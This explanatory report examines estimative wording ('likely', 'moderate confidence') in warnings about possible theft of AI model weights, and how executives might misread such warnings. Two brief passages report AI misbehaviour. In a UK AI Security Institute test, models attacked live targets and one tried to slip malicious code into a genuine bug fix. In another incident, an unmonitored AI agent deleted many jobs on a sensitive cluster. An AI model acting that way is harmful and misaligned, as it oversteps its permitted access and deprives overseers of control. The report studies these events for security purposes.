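# Estimative language and confidence levels in warnings about possible AI weight theft

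## What a warning about possible weight theft is

A warning about possible weight theft is a message from a government agency or security firm telling an AI developer that somebody may have copied its model weights, though nobody can yet prove it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a full copy can run the model. The developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

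The wording of these warnings comes from intelligence analysis. An analyst offers a judgment, which is a conclusion drawn from evidence and assumptions rather than a reported fact. A likelihood term such as "likely" indicates how probable the event is, and a confidence level (low, moderate or high) indicates how well supported the judgment is. The executive who receives the warning usually cannot see the evidence, so the company may have to rely mostly on these few words when it decides whether to disrupt its work.

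### What a thief would have

Customers use a model through the developer's website or programming interface, where the developer can check who is asking, keep records and block dangerous requests. These controls are not part of the weights. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a thief could use a stolen model's abilities without oversight and get around its safety mechanisms.

Much of the protection on Anthropic's products sits outside the model weights. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters and Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5, the public product, would therefore also have Mythos 5.

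The same commentary gives some idea of what a model can do with its safeguards off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs a model acted on its own against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. The most serious was an attempt to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. These attacks were a side effect of the test, but someone holding stolen weights could ask a model to carry them out.

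The most valuable weights may also belong to a model that no customer has used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, made a connection to cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on December 2, 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, and an adversary who obtained those discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data. Stealing the model that made the discoveries looks like one way to obtain them, since the thief could give it the same problems.

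Weight theft differs from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies abilities without taking the weights, and the copy is usually imperfect. The commentary notes that Anthropic, in its August report, expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make the other routes to a model without safeguards more expensive.

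### Why a theft can stay unproven

Stealing weights means copying files. The originals stay in place and the service keeps running, so nobody notices anything missing. Any evidence will be indirect, such as a record that some account opened the storage or an unusual flow of data out of the building.

Developers try to make such traces harder to avoid. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on the flow of data out of the systems where weights reside. A full set of weights is very large, so a thief who can only take it out slowly has to stay undetected for longer. Anthropic also proposed planting fake model weights as bait, in plans from October 2024 that it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is strong evidence of an intruder. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that no one broke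 in, because a thief who knows where the real weights are can leave the decoy alone.

A capable state can get around most of this. Its hackers may use zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, so no detection rule exists for them. It may recruit or threaten an employee whose access to the weights looks normal in the logs. Or it may break into the cloud company that hosts the weights. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of its computing providers. The developer's ability to investigate seems limited in the same way, because some of the relevant records may belong to another firm.

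Two incidents in Anthropic's August report, neither of them a weight theft, show why monitoring records matter. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key that gave them access to several models for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out and could state that they had not reached any weights. In the other incident, an unmonitored AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. If an intruder avoided or erased a developer's logs, the developer would have the same problem confirming what happened, with far more at stake.

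The government's evidence is likely to be different. An agency might have intercepted a message between hackers, heard from an informant, or found a way into a server the attackers use. This evidence is about State X and its people, and may reveal very little about what happened inside the developer's network. The agency may also be unable to show it to anyone without giving away how it was obtained. The developer has logs that the agency cannot normally see, and a warning often has to go out before anyone has combined the two sets of evidence.

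Ruling out a theft is even harder than confirming one. One reliable sighting of the weights on a foreign computer would confirm a theft, but no number of clean logs can fully rule it out. A rival's release of a model with suspiciously similar abilities is also weak evidence, because distillation, the subject of a separate advisory in September 2026, could produce the same resemblance.

### How well developers protected their weights in December 2026

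On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic still highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 of a five-level scale. The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, and grades how well a developer can protect its weights against digital or physical theft.

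| Level on the RAND scale | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|
| 3 | The developer can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government |
| 4 and 5 | The developer's defences are designed with state-backed attackers in mind |

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

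That is a fair objection to the exact grade, because an outside reviewer can miss controls that a company doesn't disclose. The reviewer can also miss weaknesses. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and the many articles that followed, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), repeat one newspaper's findings without confirming them.

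On the broader point, though, Anthropic had already conceded a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14, and its appendix on weight security, in the commentary's summary, sets out which attackers the company's current protections are for: cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are state attackers who string together new zero-days. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that higher bar, itself included. It listed ten controls, among them approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights, and blacked out its caveats on six of them without identifying which six. (Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. The number has nothing to do with level 3 on RAND's scale.)

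Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. This matters for warnings because using an insider is one of the likelier ways for a state to get weights without an obvious break-in.

People disagree about how much of the gap the companies could close. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's February 2026 post on its revised safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND for the view that robust protection against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from the national security community. Both could be right, because a company that cannot reach that level of protection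 alone may still have plenty of room to improve, though ynet noted that the price could be heavy.

None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. Faisal and EconoTimes describe how exposed the companies are, but neither alleges that anyone has taken weights. The reviews do affect how surprising a warning should be. If a developer's defences could reliably stop a state, its executives would have some reason to doubt an agency's claim that a state got in. In December 2026 they did not have that reason. Government networks appeared vulnerable too. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relayed US officials' suspicion that hackers tied to China had broken into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

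### Who writes warnings and who reads them

Intelligence agencies such as the NSA are the most likely to hold the original evidence, since part of their job is to watch foreign hackers abroad. The FBI investigates intrusions inside the United States and contacts victims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian networks, publishes advisories, often with allied agencies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Private firms do similar work for clients. The chief executive of one such firm, Strider, says hostile states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

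The form of a warning affects how much a company can learn from it. In a spoken briefing, an executive can ask what a word means and notice if the briefer hesitates, but colleagues who were not in the room hear only a retelling. A written notice gives everyone the same words, but probably less detail, because the agency will have removed anything that could expose a source. A public advisory goes to a whole industry and tends to focus on the attackers' methods, often without naming a victim. An agency that suspected a theft from one developer would have good reason to tell that developer privately, so the public record is a poor guide to how many such warnings exist.

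Inside the company, the same two sentences may go to people with different concerns. The security chief wants dates, account names and network addresses to search for. The lawyers want to know whether the company now has to tell investors or customers, which became a more pressing question for Anthropic when it listed its shares in November 2026. The chief executive has to weigh the downsides of acting, and the board may later ask why the company did or did not act.

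Some of these readers know the vocabulary well. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. A chief executive or a company lawyer, however, may never have seen the phrase "moderate confidence" used in its official sense. Even if an expert explains it correctly, the explanation may well not reach the person who decides.

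Almost all research on how people understand this kind of wording comes from other settings, such as intelligence, climate science, accounting and weather forecasting. Applying the findings to the head of an AI company is an inference, and it is stronger for some studies than for others.

### A sample warning

The following warning is invented. State X and Developer Y are placeholders.

> We assess that hackers working for State X likely gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

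It reads smoothly, and an executive at Developer Y could easily finish it believing that State X has the weights. The first sentence does not go that far. Taken phrase by phrase, it leaves a reader with a good many questions:

- "We assess": is this one agency's view or several agencies', and does anyone disagree?
- "hackers working for State X": are they government employees, or contractors who might also sell what they find? How does the agency know whom they work for?
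- "likely": how probable is that, as a number? The US rules for analytic writing, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), include a table that ties such terms to percentages, but the warning does not mention it.
- "gained access": did they copy anything? A company can shut an intruder out, but it cannot call back a copy.
- "this spring": which weeks, and do the logs still go back that far? Are the hackers still inside?
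- "systems holding Developer Y's weights": whose systems, the developer's or a cloud provider's? Which models were on them, and was an unreleased one among them?

The second sentence is probably more puzzling for most readers. It doesn't specify which claim the confidence applies to. The first sentence contains at least three claims (that somebody got in, that they worked for State X, and that it happened in spring), and the agency could be nearly sure of the intrusion while having real doubts about who was behind it. The second sentence also doesn't explain how "moderate" combines with "likely", so some readers will take "moderate" as lowering the probability further and others will take it as a reassurance.

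The most useful question may be why the agency's confidence is not high. Developer Y can do little if the agency is relying on a single informant. But if confidence is limited because nobody at the agency has seen the developer's access logs for March, the company has the missing evidence and can start checking it right away.

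## What "likely" means in an intelligence judgment

The American definition of "likely" goes back to a misunderstanding in March 1951. The Office of National Estimates, the part of the CIA that wrote the government's most authoritative forecasts, had just concluded in one of them that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the office's board, what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

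Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that this shook him more than the chairman's misreading had. About twenty specialists had worked on the draft and a committee of the intelligence agencies had reviewed it, yet the people who approved the sentence did not agree on what it meant. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on its meaning.

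### Kent's table and its opponents

Kent began by separating what an analyst knows from what an analyst concludes. His example is an officer briefing on reconnaissance photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which is about as close to plain fact as intelligence gets, because the camera recorded it. He adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether that is true, but the officer has to infer it from the aircraft parked there and the layout of the buildings. He also thinks the country will probably lengthen the runways. He has hardly any evidence for this, and there may be no answer yet, since the country's leaders may not have decided.

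Kent calls both the claim about the airfield's purpose and the forecast about the runways a "judgment or estimate". The sample warning resembles the first, because hackers either got into the systems holding Developer Y's weights this spring or did not, and if they did, some people in State X know it. "Likely" describes how strongly the agency's evidence suggests that they did.

With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent set out to attach numbers to the words. They first took eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, then realised that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had only five steps:

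- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym for "probable", which covered roughly 63% to 87%. He gave "possible" no number and reserved it for things whose odds nobody could estimate. His first rule was never to modify "possible", which formally ruled out "serious possibility".

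Even Kent's numbers were not quite consistent. A note for readers defines "unlikely" as about a one-in-four chance, although his scale puts the word at 30%. He also saw that the word makes the chance sound smaller than it is. If something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than the analyst intends.

Many colleagues resisted the idea. Some fairly important people never bothered to learn what it was, and many others laughed at it. Kent called his more serious opponents the "poets". They believed that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent admitted that they had one very good argument, which was that a careless reader will miss the meaning of even a carefully chosen word. Rank was another obstacle, since nobody was going to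 tell the head of the CIA that the phrase he had just written into a draft broke the rules. People who liked fixed scales also disagreed with each other. Photo interpreters wrote "possible" where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Kent gave up on printing his table in the back of every estimate.

Official explanations could still be very loose four decades later. The 2007 US estimate on Iran gives a single explanation for "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly", which is that they indicate a greater than even chance (reproduced in cyberwar.nl, 2012). Readers could learn from this that "likely" meant more than 50%, but not how it differed from "almost certainly".

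### The American table

US agencies now use the percentages in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version in January 2015. The directive divides the probability scale into seven bands and gives two equivalent terms for each.

| Likelihood wording | Probability wording | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
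| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use one set of terms throughout a report. If they mix the two sets, they must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same probability. Otherwise, someone who read "likely" on one page and "probable" on the next might conclude that the analyst had become less sure.

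The bands differ considerably in width. "Almost certain" covers four percentage points, while "likely" covers 25, from odds of 11 to 9, barely better than even, up to 4 to 1. "Unlikely" is just as wide as "likely" and reaches 45%, so an agency can correctly call a break-in "unlikely" while putting the chance that it happened above 40%. Kent worried about how readers would interpret "unlikely" at 30%. Neighbouring bands also share end points, so an analyst who puts the chance at exactly 80% may write either "likely" or "very likely".

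ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since 2015. One amendment changed the position of the official who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and the other made yearly training compulsory, but neither changed the table. In April 2026 ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed ICD 203, under a notice that the agencies' policies were "under review for compliance with Executive direction". An independent list, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no successor in July. The table's numbers could change if the review leads to a new version.

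### The same word in Britain and Canada

Allied governments have their own scales. Britain's Probability Yardstick comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for government analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* includes a Canadian scale, and the report is more relevant to AI developers because the centre wrote it partly for companies.

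| United States | Britain (approximate) | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance, 1–9% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 10–24% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 25–39% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, 40–59% |
| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 60–74% |
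| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 75–89% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to just under 100% | Almost certainly, 90–99% |

Suppose an American, a British and a Canadian analyst study the same evidence of a break-in, and each puts the chance at 57%. The American and the British analyst would write "likely", and the Canadian would write "roughly even chance". At 78%, the American would still write "likely", but the Canadian would write "very likely". The British analyst would have to round, because the Yardstick leaves a gap between 75% and 80%. At 91%, the Canadian could write "almost certainly", while the American would write "very likely".

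Readers could ignore these modest differences for most purposes, but they matter more when agencies from two countries issue a joint advisory. Unless a note specifies the scale, "likely" in a joint American and Canadian warning could mean 55–80% or 60–74%, and the two agencies may not have noticed the difference.

The oddest entry is the British "realistic possibility". Kent wanted to abolish the practice of putting adjectives in front of "possibility", although PHIA has at least given this phrase a number. A reader who has never seen the Yardstick has to guess what odds it means, much as the Policy Planning Staff did in 1951.

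Each of these percentages represents how strongly an analyst believes a statement after weighing the evidence, not a measured frequency. An analyst who gives 70% has usually not counted seven real break-ins among ten similar alarms. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that its percentages do not come from statistical analysis. PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. PHIA also specifies that its terms apply both to forecasts and to whether something "has occurred", which is how the sample warning uses them.

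### Whom the rules bind

ICD 203 binds the US intelligence agencies. It does not apply to "purely law enforcement information", and in a document that mixes the two, it covers only the intelligence. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2023) describes the directive as governing "finished all-source intelligence products", meaning completed reports that draw on every available kind of intelligence. A hurried phone call to a developer's security chief is not such a report.

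A company may receive a warning in which "likely" has no defined percentage range. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so its finished assessments have to use the ICD 203 terms. CISA is outside the intelligence community, so the directive does not require it to use them. If CISA passes on an intelligence agency's sentence unchanged, the original percentages presumably still apply, but the company could not tell that from the word alone.

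The FBI is both an intelligence agency and a police force. Its assessment of domestic extremism, *Black Identity Extremists Likely Motivated to Target Law Enforcement Officers* (2017), reprints the ICD 203 chart in an appendix and explains that the FBI uses only the "likely" set of terms. The assessment is not about hacking, but an executive who received a document in that format could look up what "likely" means. But when an FBI agent contacts a company during a criminal investigation, the information may be purely law enforcement information, and the agent would then be free to use "likely" as people do in conversation.

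Private security firms choose their own definitions. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that gives security advice to its members, follows ICD 203 in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, which includes a chart of the terms and a note that the center's analysts often swap "high" and "very". According to the report of the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020), private intelligence teams were among those starting to review their past work each year against the ICD 203 standards.

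FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer break-ins, prefers NATO's terms. Its *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, which advises writers of cyber threat intelligence, defines "likely" as 60% to 90%. A security firm that followed this advice would call an 85% chance "likely", but the NSA would call it "very likely". FIRST adds that the percentages show how some of the terms relate to each other and do not express "quantitative probability". It is hard to see how an executive could use a 60% that is not a probability. NATO's 2016 manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, is now inactive.

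British rules are similarly limited to government analysts. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* covers members of the government's intelligence analysis profession, who use the Yardstick when they assess intelligence from all sources. Under PHIA's common standards, they should also explain any other probability wording they use. These rules don't apply to British security firms that sell threat reports.

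Even analysts who are subject to the rules may not follow them closely. Dhami (2018) studied the language of intelligence analysts and found that they used a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty. They did not use all the phrases on the official lists, and may have used some in a different sense from the official one. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that newly hired analysts at four military organisations received no training in ICD 203 during the pandemic. One of the four was US Cyber Command, whose work is the closest to a case of weight theft.

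In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework, although words such as "likely" were common. This is one person's recollection rather than a count. The analyst wants to replace the seven bands with four, and argues that the present table makes analysts think in steps of five percentage points. That is a poor description of "likely", which spans 25 points. A remark about a customer who only needed to know that something "was likely, and more than probable" is more telling, because the analyst seems to regard "likely" as the stronger word, while ICD 203 treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms.

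### What "likely" commits the sample warning's author to

Suppose the sample warning comes from an agency that follows ICD 203. "Likely" then means a 55% to 80% chance that hackers working for State X gained access this spring to systems holding Developer Y's weights. That leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the statement is false, which is ICD 203's range for "unlikely". The agency could have written that its statement was "unlikely" to be wrong and meant the same thing, though an executive might well have found that wording less alarming.

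The words "We assess" do not change the probability. Kent dealt with a similar problem in the phrase "we believe it likely". His list treated both "we believe" and "likely" as meaning about 75%, so a literal-minded reader could multiply the two and get 56%. Kent answered that "likely" alone gives the odds and "we believe" only makes the sentence sound more modest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security similarly uses "we assess" to mark an analyst's conclusion and a separate word to give its probability. ICD 203 also keeps the confidence level out of the sentence that contains "likely", so the sample warning gives it in a second sentence.

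The reader still doesn't know where in the band the agency stands. The odds at 80% are more than three times the odds at 55%, and a company might reasonably respond to them differently. Two analysts could also approve the warning with 58% and 78% in mind and never discover that they disagreed. Still, analysts who all follow the table can differ by at most 25 points, which is a big improvement on 1951, when Kent's colleagues were 60 points apart.

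If Developer Y does not know which scale the author used, "likely" could mean anything from 55% to 90%, the combined range of the American, British, Canadian and FIRST scales. If the author used no scale, the company can infer little more than that the author thinks the statement is probably true. Developer Y could easily ask the sender which scale applies, or what number the analysts had in mind.

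### How anyone could tell whether it was right

One case cannot show whether "likely" was the right word. If investigators established that the hackers never got in, the agency could fairly reply that its judgment had allowed up to a 45% chance of that. Checking the word requires many judgments. Of 100 statements that an agency called "likely", between 55 and 80 should turn out to be true. If 95 did, "likely" was too weak a word, even though the agency's warnings were nearly always correct.

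ODNI had this sort of check in mind when it asked for clear wording, which "permits assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available". The check is poorly suited to warnings about weight theft because there are probably few of them, and small samples prove little. If an agency's "likely" were really no better than a coin toss and it issued 20 independent warnings, there would be about a 41% chance that between 11 and 16 of them would prove true, which would put the agency inside its official band. With 100 warnings, the chance would still be about 18%.

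The sample warning is in one respect easier to check than a forecast. A forecast of an attack can turn out wrong because the warning led someone to prevent the attack. The sample warning is about last spring, so nothing Developer Y does now can change whether it is true.

The information needed to check a warning may never arrive. Proof of a real break-in may turn up years later, for example when one of the hackers defects, but it is much harder to prove that no break-in happened. The resolved cases will therefore tend to be those in which the warning was correct, which will make the agency's record look better than it is.

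## What exactly is said to be likely: access, copying or possession

In the sample warning, "likely" describes the chance that hackers gained access to systems holding Developer Y's weights. The chief executive probably cares more about whether State X can now run the model, and the chance of that may be much lower.

### From an attempt to a usable copy

An agency that suspects a theft over a network could be making any of five claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

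- The attackers tried to get in. Fake login pages aimed at the developer's engineers would be evidence of this.
- They got into the network. An employee's account might have logged in from a server that State X's hackers often use.
- They reached systems holding weights. The storage system's own records might include a visit that no employee can account for.
- They copied the weights out. Someone might notice a large, unexplained flow of data leaving the building.
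- They hold a complete, usable copy. The best evidence would be a sighting of the model running on a foreign computer.

Attackers must gain access before they can copy the weights, and must copy them before they can possess a usable copy, so each step is at most as likely as the one before it. If the agency puts the chance of access to the weight systems at 0.65, and hackers with that access would have a 0.5 chance of copying the weights out, the chance that they got access and copied the weights is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. Some copies would be useless because the transfer broke off or the thief cannot decrypt the files. If 80% of copies are complete and usable, the chance of possession is 0.325 × 0.8 = 0.26.

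Under ICD 203, 65% is "likely" and 26% is "unlikely", so the agency could correctly write that State X likely gained access and is unlikely to have the weights. A reader who mistakes access for possession would overestimate the probability of possession by a factor of two and a half, at 65% instead of 26%. If the probabilities of the two later steps stay the same, any access probability in the "likely" band (55% to 80%) gives a possession probability between 22% and 32%, which is "unlikely".

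The result depends on the 0.5 and the 0.8, which are invented. Strict limits on outgoing data would lower the chance of copying, and a month of undisturbed access would raise it. But "likely" access amounts to "likely" possession only if the later steps are close to certain. If the probability of access is 0.65, each of the two later steps would need a probability of about 0.92. The agency may be badly placed to estimate these probabilities, since the company holds the records of outgoing data. It may have written about access because that is all it has evidence of.

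The 0.5 in this calculation is the chance of copying if the hackers had access. Using the overall chance of copying instead would count the doubt about access twice. The 0.26 covers only this break-in. State X might also have obtained the weights from an employee or a cloud provider, which would raise the total chance that it has them.

Sometimes possession is clear before anyone knows how the access or copying happened. In June 2023 Microsoft found that Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators tie to China, was forging login tokens with one of Microsoft's own signing keys and reading US officials' email. Possession was practically certain, because the group was using the key on Microsoft's systems. But according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the report of a US government inquiry, Microsoft still did not know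 nine months later how or when the group had obtained the key. A developer is less likely to discover stolen weights through their use, because the thief can run the model on their own computers without using the developer's systems again.

### How readers slide from one claim to another

The 2007 US estimate on Iran opened with the high-confidence judgment that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. A footnote defined "program" as weapon design and covert uranium work, not the declared civil enrichment that the Bush administration was trying to stop through sanctions. The next judgment was that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, recounts how the public row obscured both qualifications. As the Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted, many observers concluded that Iran no longer wanted nuclear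 weapons, although the analysts had written that they did not know Iran's intentions.

Better definitions of the likelihood terms would not have prevented this. ODNI (2007) included a text box explaining phrases such as "we judge" and the difference between likelihood and confidence. Readers misunderstood what the analysts were sure of, rather than how sure they were. Treverton thinks the estimate should at least have opened with a prominent warning about what it did not cover. Some people in that dispute had political reasons to misread the estimate, which an executive at Developer Y would not share. But the sample warning has no footnote that a careful executive could go back to.

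News reports can also blur this distinction. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) first reports that criminals stole "AI-specific data" from Fireworks, which provides AI systems to other companies. Greig later writes that the hackers "gained access" to datasets and other AI-related data. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a customer could not tell from them whether the AI data left the company's systems or whether it included any weights.

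### Phrases that avoid a probability

Several common phrases sound like estimates but leave the probability open. None of these five appears in ICD 203's table:

- "No evidence of theft" means that whoever looked did not find any. They may have looked hard or hardly at all.
- "We cannot rule out theft" means that the chance is above zero. Analysts tend to write this about something they consider improbable but too serious to leave out. A developer could truthfully say it on any day of the year.
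- "Consistent with theft" means that a theft could have produced the evidence. Something innocent might have produced it too, as when a large transfer at night turns out to be a backup.
- "Credible reporting of theft" describes the source. An honest, well-placed informant may only have heard a colleague boast. ODNI requires analysts to keep such reports apart from their own judgments, so a company that hears only about the reporting should ask what the agency itself concludes.
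- "May have stolen" gives no odds at all, much like Kent's "possible".

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the loss of its signing key to a crash dump, a snapshot that a system saves when it fails. The post stated as findings that the key had been in the dump and that staff had moved the dump to a less secure network, where the hackers had access to an engineer's account. Microsoft called theft through that account "the most probable mechanism" and acknowledged that it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

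Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024. In the correction, Microsoft said it had originally claimed that the hackers' access "may have resulted from a crash dump", which is much weaker than the original "most probable". The original post had also called moving the dump "consistent with our standard debugging processes". Microsoft now explained that it had meant only that its rules at the time did not forbid the move, so it could have happened.

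Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked through operational errors and that the hackers then found it through the engineer's account. Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the mistakes in the post were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause could not properly judge whether it had fixed the problem. If an AI developer announced a probable route for a theft and later found that the evidence was missing, its partners would be in the same position.

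### When "no evidence" is informative

*Breaking an Addiction To False Certainty* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2021) quotes a post in which the blogger Scott Alexander complains that science communicators use "no evidence" both when a claim is plausible but nobody has checked it and when there is solid evidence that it is false. An executive who hears "no evidence of theft" has to find out which of these is closer to the truth.

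Downey writes in *Absence of Evidence* that an observation is evidence against a hypothesis if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Finding no trace of a theft is therefore evidence against one to the extent that a theft would have left traces.

Take the 32.5% chance, from the sum above, that hackers copied the weights. Developer Y searches its logs and finds no sign of copying. Imagine 2,000 companies in this position, of which 650 really lost a copy. If the search catches nine copies out of ten and never raises a false alarm, it misses 65. The other 1,350 companies also find nothing, because nothing happened. Among the 1,415 companies with a clean result, 65 have lost their weights, or about 5%. A weaker search changes the answer a good deal:

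| Chance that the search would catch a real copy | Chance of copying after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 5% |
| 50% | about 19% |
| 10% | about 30% |

All these companies could truthfully say, "We found no evidence that anyone copied our weights." This is very good news from the company with the best search, but from the one with the worst, it lowers the probability of copying by about two percentage points.

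How well investigators can search for a break-in depends largely on which records were kept long before it happened. The State Department discovered the 2023 email intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for an extra log of mailbox access and had written its own alerts for it. Few other victims, if any, had bought that log. Those without it could have reported "no evidence" of an intrusion in good faith while the hackers were reading their email, and Microsoft could not supply the missing records afterwards. Microsoft found no sign of a break-in to its identity system, although outsiders clearly had one of its keys. If Storm-0558 had never used the key, Microsoft might still have no evidence that anyone had taken it.

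The date of a statement matters too. On January 19, 2024, a week after detecting a break-in by Russian state hackers, Microsoft (2024) announced that there was "no evidence" that they had reached source code or AI systems. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories. The January statement may well have been true when Microsoft made it, since the company said it had seen the new access "in recent weeks", but it was out of date on source code within two months. The March update did not mention AI systems.

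People who are used to thinking in probabilities may discount the phrase "no evidence". Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* describes a study that found no significant sign that a new coronavirus variant was less lethal, a result the *Financial Times* reported as "no evidence". Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their probability that the variant was less lethal from 72% to only 63%, and later raised it to 80%. They could read the study and see how little it had tested, which an executive who receives a one-line reassurance usually can't do.

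The absence of a visible copy also means little if a thief would have kept the model secret anyway. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported an account from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Harris had heard from an insider that a security official at an unnamed AI laboratory had supposedly told a colleague that the laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. The account is second-hand at best, and it describes one official's reasoning in 2024, not any developer's position in 2026.

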